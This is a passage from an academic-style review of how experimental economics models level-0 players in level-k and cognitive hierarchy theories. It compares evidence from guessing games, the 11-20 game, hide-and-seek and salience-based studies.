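The test rejects a uniform distribution for the original data but not for the new data. However, 11 people are too few to show that level-0 play is uniform. With a sample that small, the test rejects uniform play at the 5% level only if the share of people below some number differs from the uniform prediction by at least about 39 percentage points.

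In both experiments, higher-level players had a fairly accurate idea of level-0 play. Across the two samples combined, level-0 players suggested 57 on average, and higher-level players expected them to suggest 56. A player who expects 57 names 38, while one who expects 50, the average under uniform play, names 33. Assuming that level-0 players choose uniformly is therefore not far off in this game, even if they do not.

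Burchardi and Penczynski suggested that beliefs rise above 50 because the fraction two-thirds draws attention to higher numbers. Wang and colleagues' later rounds give this idea little support. When they changed the fraction to one-third, which should have pulled beliefs below 50, the average belief was still 54.

### Choices made while still thinking

In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) recorded how people's numbers changed as they thought. Sixty students at New York University had three minutes to guess two-thirds of the average number that eight earlier students had named. They won $10 if they came closer than all eight. They could change their number at any time during the three minutes. The computer then picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to the number they had selected at that moment. Students therefore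 had a reason to choose a sensible number quickly and to replace it as soon as they thought of a better one.

Agranov and colleagues classified students as naive if they selected a number above 64 at any point after the first 40 seconds. Such numbers make little sense, because 64 does at least as well whatever the earlier students chose. By this definition, 47% of the students were naive, although only about 10% of all students ended on a number above 64.

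The naive students' numbers averaged 51.6 over the three minutes and changed little. An earlier draft of the study, *The Process of Choice in Guessing Games* (2010), also found that early choices averaged 50. Wright and Leyton-Brown summarise that draft as finding no significant difference from uniform play. The published paper is more cautious. Only 22% of naive students finished above 64, compared with the roughly one third expected if they had chosen uniformly.

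An average of 50 is weak evidence of uniform play, since it would also result if everyone named 50. The definition of "naive" also affects the average, because it excludes level-0 players who never try a high number. It favours people who experiment, and the naive students changed their number 51 times on average, compared with 9 for the others.

The two guessing-game studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Burchardi and Penczynski rejected a uniform distribution, while Agranov and colleagues' main finding concerns an average. The averages do differ, at 62 and 52. But the replication used Burchardi and Penczynski's method and found 50, so the gap may come from chance or from differences between the students.

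The studies also count different people as level 0. A student who selected 80 after 45 seconds and then worked out 33 counts as naive in the second study, but did not stop at level 0. Half of the naive students finished at 41 or below, so some of them may also have moved past level 0. In the team experiments, having to persuade somebody may have encouraged people to reason further. Both effects would make the level-0 share higher in the second study.

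### The same people in different games

Wang and colleagues' participants also played three versions of the 11–20 game, in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. The numbers are in a row of boxes, and a player whose box is immediately to the left of the opponent's gets 20 extra points. The Basic version lists the numbers in ascending order. The Extreme version runs from 19 down to 11 and then ends with 20, while the Moderate version puts 19 in the middle. Participants played every game with a teammate, sending messages as before, and received no feedback between games.

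| Game | Clearly level 0 | At least one step of reasoning | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, two-thirds | 15% | 65% | 19% |
| Guessing game, one-third | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Guessing game, one-half | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 11–20 game, Extreme | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| 11–20 game, Moderate | 26% | 54% | 19% |
| 11–20 game, Basic | 18% | 60% | 22% |

Participants played each set of three games in the order shown, so practice may explain part of the fall from 43% to 18%. It can't explain the difference between 15% and 43% in the first game of each set, because half the participants started with the guessing games and half with the 11–20 games. How far people reasoned in one type of game was only weakly correlated with how far they reasoned in the other (correlations of 0.26 and 0.27, neither significant at the 5% level). Stopping at level 0 therefore seems to depend at least as much on the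 game as on the person.

The guessing game provides little evidence about which payoff rule level-0 players follow. Any number below 100 could win the prize and any number could win nothing, so the best-case and worst-case rules barely narrow the choice. The Extreme 11–20 game is more informative because each rule selects a single number. The worst-case rule selects 20, which guarantees 20 points, and the best-case rule selects 19, which pays 39 if the opponent chooses 18. Of the 31 people clearly at level 0, 12 suggested 20 and 8 suggested 19. Together they make up 65% of the suggestions, compared with the 20% expected if all ten numbers were equally likely.

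But a level-1 player who expects an opponent to choose uniformly at random would also pick 19, because it earns 21 on average, so the choice again fits both explanations.

Higher-level players were less accurate about level 0 in this game. Those who revealed a belief put a 70% probability on 20, but only 39% of the level-0 players suggested it. In the Extreme version, this difference changes the best response. The box to the left of 20 contains 11, so choosing it earns an expected 11 + 0.70 × 20 = 25 points if the belief is right. Against the actual level-0 players it earns only 18.7, less than the 20 points a player can get for certain.

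### Estimates from fitted models

Estimates from models fitted to many games vary even more. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, the share at level 0 is e^(−τ), so the τ of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommend implies 22%. The table compares this with later estimates.

| Model | Starting rule | Data | Share at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Uniform | Recommended value | 22% |
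| Cognitive hierarchy, fitted τ | Uniform | 10 experiments | 47–50% |
| Level-k with random errors | Uniform | 10 experiments | 18% |
| Stahl and Wilson's model | Uniform | 10 experiments | 32% |
| QCH | Uniform | 10 experiments | 32% |
| QCH | Linear4 | 10 experiments | 37% |
| QCH | Linear8 | 10 experiments | 58% |
| QCH | Uniform | 12 experiments | 33% |
| QCH | ElementaryNet | 12 experiments | Over 70% |

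Wright and Leyton-Brown made the estimates from ten experiments, and d'Eon and colleagues made those from twelve. The 47% to 50% range comes from the detailed analysis in the 2017 paper, where τ is 0.70 to 0.76. That paper's introduction gives a lower range for τ, 0.51 to 0.59, which would imply 55% to 60%.

Even if level-0 players are assumed to choose uniformly at random, their estimated share depends on how the model handles mistakes. In the noiseless cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players choose at random, so every choice that no higher level would make is attributed to them. The level-k model in the table has a separate error rate, but random errors look the same as random level-0 play. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 95% interval for the level-0 share in that model therefore runs from 1% to 42%.

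The estimated share of level-0 players also depends on the games. For the noiseless cognitive hierarchy model, the median estimate of τ is 1.43 in Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data, which implies that 24% of players are at level 0. In the four games with more than five actions per player, the median is 0.22, which implies 80%.

Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that a high estimate could mean the model is wrong. They reply that they also found substantial shares of level-0 players in models that allow for error separately. This reply is stronger for Stahl and Wilson's model, where the 95% interval is 29% to 35%, than for level-k. But a narrow interval shows only that the estimate is precise if the model is right.

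### Why richer rules raise the share

A fitted model assigns choices to whichever level describes them best, so a more flexible level-0 rule can move choices from higher levels to level 0. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 choose at random, 45 choose the action with the highest average payoff, and 25 respond to the mixture of the other two groups. If level 0 is uniform random choice, a cognitive hierarchy model places 30 people at level 0, 45 at level 1 and 25 at level 2. If the level-0 rule can represent both random choice and choosing the highest average payoff, the model can place 75 people at level 0 and 25 at level 1, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

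The same relabelling could account for most of the rise with ElementaryNet. In d'Eon and colleagues' baseline, 33% of players are at level 0, which corresponds to a τ of about 1.1 and puts another 37% at level 1. Moving all of level 1 into level 0 would raise the level-0 share to 70%, close to ElementaryNet's figure.

ElementaryNet also predicts better than the baseline, so relabelling cannot be the whole explanation. D'Eon and colleagues suggest that the baseline had to represent much non-strategic reasoning as imperfect strategic behaviour.

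Wright and Leyton-Brown's three QCH estimates fit this account. Linear4 adds four all-or-nothing rules, none of which averages payoffs, and the estimated share of level-0 players rises by only 5 percentage points. Linear8 has graded best-case and worst-case rules, which together come close to averaging, and the share jumps to 58%.

The three estimates also describe different behaviour. Under a uniform start, the 32% at level 0 choose completely at random. Under linear8, where the noise weight is almost zero, the 58% at level 0 nearly always respond to payoffs. A higher share at level 0 therefore does not mean more people are choosing thoughtlessly.

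The estimates are closer together if we count everyone who ignores the opponent's incentives, which includes level 1 when level 0 plays uniformly at random. This total is 56% with τ at 1.5, about 68% in Wright and Leyton-Brown's QCH, 70% in d'Eon and colleagues' baseline and 74% in Stahl and Wilson's model. Level 0 alone accounts for 58% in Linear8 and just over 70% in ElementaryNet.

The written arguments give a lower figure for level 0 because they can reveal beliefs that don't show up in choices. In Wang and colleagues' two-thirds guessing game, 31 of the 72 participants wrote messages that required at least one step of reasoning but not two. The research assistants counted these participants as strategic because they had considered what other people would do. A flexible model fitted only to choices in payoff tables could classify such players as level 0.

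However large the share at level 0, the models must include some players who respond to others, since ElementaryNet predicts poorly without its higher levels. How far these players reason is much less clear. D'Eon and colleagues found that allowing either one or three levels above level 0 gave predictions statistically indistinguishable from those with a full Poisson range of levels. Allowing two did somewhat worse, but still far better than the baseline.

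## What happens when payoffs give no reason to prefer any action?

Estimates of how many people stop at level 0 come mostly from games in which some actions have better payoffs than others. In a hide-and-seek game, no action is better than another until a player has some idea of where the opponent will go. The hider puts a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the seeker opens one box. If that box contains the prize, the seeker gets 1 and the hider 0; otherwise the payoffs are reversed.

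Each box gives the hider 0 against one of the seeker's choices and 1 against the other three, and gives the seeker 1 against one of the hider's choices and 0 against the other three. For each player, all four boxes therefore have the same best case, worst case, average and largest regret. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1 and always differ by 1, so the welfare and fairness rules do not distinguish between the boxes either, and the symmetric rule does not apply. Wright and Leyton-Brown's formula drops every rule that does not distinguish between the actions, which leaves only the uniform start. Every box is equally good against an opponent who chooses uniformly, so all higher levels choose uniformly too. This is also the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the seeker a 25% chance of winning.

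People do not play this way. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran the game in the 1990s, and Crawford and Iriberri (2007) reanalysed their results in *Fatal Attraction*. In the version above, 40% of the 53 hiders and 45% of the 62 seekers chose the third box, "central A". Only 24% of each group chose an end box. At these frequencies, a seeker would find the prize 32% of the time.

### Starting from the boxes that stand out

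Crawford and Iriberri explain this with a level-k model in which level-0 players favour salient boxes, the ones that stand out. B is salient because of its label. Crawford and Iriberri assume that the end boxes are salient because of their position, which makes central A the least salient. In the version that fits best, level-0 players choose one of the two ends more than half the time, B more than a quarter of the time, and each end more often than B. The rule is the same for hiders and seekers, and nobody actually plays at level 0.

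| Level | Share of players | Hider chooses | Seeker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Central A | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | B or either end |

Level-1 hiders expect seekers to look in the salient boxes, so they hide in central A. Level-1 seekers look in the end boxes, where they expect to find level-0 hiders. Level-2 seekers expect level-1 hiders, so they open central A, while level-2 hiders avoid the ends. Players choose with equal probability among equally good boxes.

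The share of hiders in central A is then 19% plus half of 32%, or 35%. The share of seekers there is 32% plus half of 24%, or 44%. The next table compares the model with the combined results of six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers.

| | End A | B | Central A | End A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders, observed | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| Hiders, model | 21% | 24% | 35% | 21% |
| Seekers, observed | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |
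| Seekers, model | 18% | 20% | 44% | 18% |

The model explains why seekers choose central A more often than hiders do, without assuming that the two groups think differently. It requires only that levels 2 and 3 together are more than twice as common as level 1.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. The model treats the two ends alike, so it is fitted to only four independent frequencies, two for each role. It has three adjustable shares, plus a choice of whether B or the ends are the most salient boxes. A model in which level-0 players avoid salient boxes fits slightly better. So does an equilibrium model in which seekers like choosing salient boxes and hiders dislike it, although the hiders' dislike must be nearly twice as strong as the seekers' liking.

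Crawford and Iriberri therefore tested whether their model could predict other games. In a card game by Barry O'Neill, each player chooses an ace, a two, a three or a joker. They used the same shares of players at each level as in hide-and-seek and assumed that the ace and the joker were salient. The better-fitting version of the model predicted that 56% of players in one role and 51% in the other would choose the joker. The actual figures were 56% and 64%, while the equilibrium prediction was 40% for both roles. These results give the model some support, although there were only 25 players in each role. In a second, more complex game, none of the models predicted well.

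Researchers can test separately from the game whether the end boxes really stand out. Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, measured the salience of the four boxes in nine ways. When 405 students simply had to click on a box, 21% chose the first A, 38% B, 35% central A and 6% the last A. When 90 people rated how conspicuous the boxes were from 0 to 10, B averaged 7.5 and the other three between 5.3 and 5.7. On every measure, B was the most salient box and central A was more salient than the last A.

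Wolff then used the measured patterns as the level-0 rule in Crawford and Iriberri's model. The best pattern had a mean squared error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0003 for the original assumption and 0.0097 for equilibrium. Wolff's participants came from a different country from the original players, but the measured patterns also did poorly on hide-and-seek data that Wolff had collected with Timo Heinrich. The model therefore works well only with a level-0 rule that does not match what people report as salient.

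A simpler possibility is that many people choose a box without reasoning about the opponent. Wolff (2021) found that people, even hiders, favour the same kinds of labels in these games as when they bet on a lottery by themselves. If both players tend to pick the same favourites, seekers will win more than 25% of the time. But this alone does not explain why seekers choose central A more often than hiders do.

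### Can one start serve four roles?

A more demanding test is whether the same level-0 rule works across games with the same labels but different aims. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) compared hide-and-seek with a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same label, and a discoordination game, in which both win if they choose different labels. Payoffs give no reason to prefer one label to another in any of these games.

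They used 36 sets of four or eight boxes, each with an obvious odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". They shuffled the boxes for each pair of players. Two hundred people played hide-and-seek and 80 played the other two games, without feedback until the end.

The researchers tested three assumptions together: that people follow the level-k model, that level-0 players choose the same way in all four roles, and that each level is equally common in all four roles. They inferred level 0's favourite label from the coordinators' choices instead of assuming it was the odd one, because in a coordination game every higher level chooses whatever level 0 chooses most often. The favourite was the odd label in every set but one, which the researchers dropped.

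The model then determines which levels choose the odd label in the other roles. Level-1 seekers choose it because they expect level-0 hiders to be there. Level-1 hiders and discoordinators avoid it. Level-2 discoordinators then choose it because they expect their partners to be elsewhere, and so on.

| Role | Levels that choose the odd label | Observed, four boxes | Observed, eight boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
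| Coordinator | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 79% | 76% |
| Discoordinator | 2 and 4 | 23% | 15% |
| Hider | 3 and 4 | 15% | 9% |
| Seeker | 1 and 4 | 28% | 25% |

Write π₁ to π₄ for the shares of levels 1 to 4. Averaged over discoordinators, hiders and seekers, the predicted share choosing the odd label is

[(π₂ + π₄) + (π₃ + π₄) + (π₁ + π₄)] / 3 = (1 + 2π₄) / 3.

This predicted average is at least a third, whatever share of players is at each level. The observed average was 22% with four boxes and 16% with eight. If players made as many errors as the coordinators seemed to make, the minimum would fall only to 31% with four boxes and 28% with eight. With four boxes, the observed average is below even the 25% that random choice would produce, so no mixture of the predicted levels and random players could explain it.

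The model also predicts that the number of boxes makes no difference, apart from a small effect of errors. Yet hiders and discoordinators chose the odd label significantly less often when there were eight boxes. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that level-0 behaviour would have to vary with the player's role to fit their data. They see this as a serious problem, because the roles differ only in their strategic features, and level 0 is supposed to be non-strategic.

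### Crawford's reply

Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replies that nobody should expect level 0 to be the same in all these games, because even a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding. Crawford also argues that people in pure coordination games often reason as a team rather than by level-k thinking, in which case their choices would not reveal which label level 0 favours.

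This weakens the test, but a shared level-0 rule still cannot explain the results when the coordination games are left out. Suppose level-0 players in the other three roles avoid the odd label and treat all other labels alike. By the same reasoning as before, the average share choosing the odd label is then (2/3)(1 − π₄). To match the 22% observed with four boxes, about two-thirds of all players would have to be at level 4. A uniform level-0 rule also cannot explain the results, because it predicts no difference between hiders and seekers.

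Level 0 can differ between hiders and seekers without being strategic in Wright and Leyton-Brown's sense. Under their definition, a rule that ignores the other player's payoffs cannot be strategic, and hiders can see from their own payoffs that matching loses. A player could therefore follow the rule "choose what stands out if matching wins, and avoid it otherwise" without using the opponent's payoffs. But someone who avoids the odd label because seekers will look there has formed a belief and responded to it, as a level-1 player does. Crawford and Iriberri make a similar point about an earlier model with different level-0 rules for hiders and seekers, in which level 0 behaves much like level 1 in their own model.

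The two sides also disagree about how surprising the original fit was. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues count 18 possible patterns, defined by the box hiders choose most, the box seekers choose most, and which group favours its choice more strongly. Plausible versions of Crawford and Iriberri's model can produce seven of them. Crawford replies that this count treats all the patterns as equally likely, whereas the observed one is hard to explain without players who respond to each other in steps. Wolff's measurements weaken this reply, because the steps produce the observed pattern only from a starting point that people's own reports do not support.

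Crawford proposes combining level-k thinking with team reasoning and using experiments to find out which games prompt each kind of reasoning. The combination could describe behaviour better, but until those results exist, the modeller still has to decide which kind applies to a new game.

### Measuring salience before people choose

A modeller has less freedom if something other than the players' choices determines which actions are salient. *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games* (Li and Camerer, 2022) used a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict where people look in the first few seconds after seeing an image. The network gives every point in the image a salience score.

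In their games, two players saw the same image and each chose a point, around which the computer drew a circle. The players matched if their circles overlapped, which would happen 7.1% of the time if they chose at random. When both wanted to match, they chose points that were on average more salient than 87% of the image. They matched about 75% of the time in images with one salient centre, but about 20% of the time in an image with seven.

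In the hide-and-seek version, the average salience rank of the chosen points was 53% for hiders and 61% for seekers, compared with 50% for random choice. Seekers won 9% of the time, slightly more than the 7.1% expected in equilibrium. This small advantage was the same when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten and when they removed the time limit.

Li and Camerer built the scores into a quantal cognitive hierarchy. A level-0 player chooses point n with probability

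P₀(n) = exp[λ(1 + μSₙ)] / Σ exp[λ(1 + μSₘ)],

where Sₙ is the point's salience rank within its image and the sum runs over all points m. The parameter μ (mu) measures the pull of salience, and setting it to 0 gives the uniform start. Higher levels consider salience only because they expect others to respond to it.

The model's log-likelihood in the matching game was only about 10% worse with parameters estimated from hide-and-seek than with parameters estimated from the matching game itself. This is more encouraging than what Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found, but the test is also easier. Everyone in a matching game does well to choose what others find salient, so any level-0 rule that favours salient points will predict the right direction.

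The results are weak evidence of how many players are at level 0. The fitted values of τ, 0.4 for hiders and 0.1 for seekers, imply that 67% of hiders and 90% of seekers are at level 0. In a level-k version that fits about equally well, the shares are 29% and 17%.

Options can also stand out for reasons other than visual salience. Li and Camerer showed 61 students a map devised by the economist Thomas Schelling and paid them if they chose the same meeting place as someone else. 59% chose a bridge, and 25% chose a spot marked with an x, which the network had not rated as salient. When other participants read a list of the places instead, 49% chose the x and 5% chose the bridge. A modeller therefore needs to know how the options are presented to players, as well as what the options are.

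### Starts that suit a single game

Some researchers avoid the problem by designing a game with an obvious starting point. *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game in which players request an amount in shekels, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The natural start is to ask for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all players reasoned for at most three levels.

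Higher-level players make the same choices whether level 0 asks for 20 or chooses at random, as Arad pointed out in an earlier abstract. Asking for 19 is the best response to both. But the best-case rule, another plausible start, selects 19, so level 1 asks for 18. A request for 18 can therefore come from a level-1 or a level-2 player, depending on the start.

Even a natural starting point does not guarantee good predictions in similar games. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018), in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, replicated the original results and used the data to predict play in five games with a very similar structure. The most accurate models assumed that everyone knows that everyone's choices are noisy. A seminar abstract for the same project, the Tinbergen Institute's *Noisy Introspection in the “11-20” Game* (2013), reports that the level-k model predicted no better than Nash equilibrium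 in these games. The abstract attributes this to the assumption of exact best responses, so the starting point may not be the problem.

In a separate 2007 paper on auctions, Crawford and Iriberri used two level-0 rules, random bidding and truthful bidding. Truthful bidders offer what they think the object is worth, given what they know.

Suppose two people bid for the total amount of money in both their wallets. Each knows only what is in their own, and every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. A truthful bidder bids their own amount plus 50, the average amount in the other wallet.

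A level-1 player with 40 bids 90 if the opponent bids at random, because winning then reveals nothing about the other wallet. If the opponent is truthful and has y, the player pays y + 50 for a prize worth y + 40 and loses 10 with every win, so the player should bid 50 or less. Of the two starts, only the random one predicts the "winner's curse" at level 1, in which people overpay because they overlook what winning reveals.

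Asking for 20 and bidding truthfully are both reasonable starts, but neither applies to other kinds of games, such as the stag hunt, which has no truthful bid. When modellers choose a new start for each game, a good fit may reflect their insight into that game as much as the way people reason. They also cannot safely compare how far people reason in different games, because changing the start can change the level that a choice implies. With the payoff-based rules, modellers don't need a new start for each game, because they can apply the same rules and weights to any payoff table before anyone has played.

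### Do payoffs and salience compete?

Payoffs clearly separate the actions in the stag hunt but not in hide-and-seek, where labels may be the only thing that does. Li and Camerer looked for an effect of visual salience in Polonio and colleagues' payoff tables and found little. The network predicted where players looked rather well, including their tendency to look more at the top row and the left column. But across all players, salience did not affect how often they chose the equilibrium action. Players who mainly compared the two payoffs within each outcome showed a hint of an effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests).

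Payoffs and salience compete in some games between these extremes. Crawford and Iriberri describe coordination experiments by Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people responded strongly to both labels and small differences in payoff. In the "name-your-prize" game from the Thurgau Institute of Economics' *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, players choose 27, 30 or 33 euros and receive it unless their opponent chooses the same amount. People tend to choose the lowest and highest amounts more often than the middle one. A level-k model with a uniform or best-case start never predicts a choice of 27, because its higher levels only alternate between 33 and 30. Cluster analysis identified a group of players who expect others to favour the middle amount, perhaps more because of its position than its payoff.

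Wright and Leyton-Brown found in 2014 that features of a game's presentation helped to predict choices, which also suggests that payoff rules are incomplete even for ordinary payoff tables. On present evidence, salience matters more and payoffs matter less when the payoffs do not clearly favour an action.

A single model could allow for both by adding salience to the weighted rules at level 0. In hide-and-seek, the payoff rules would drop out, and salience alone would determine the level-0 choice. In the stag hunt, salience would be one weighted rule among several, and its weight could be small. The modeller would have to measure salience separately and fix the weights before seeing how people played. Even then, the modeller would have to explain why 79% of coordinators but only 15% of hiders choose the same odd label.
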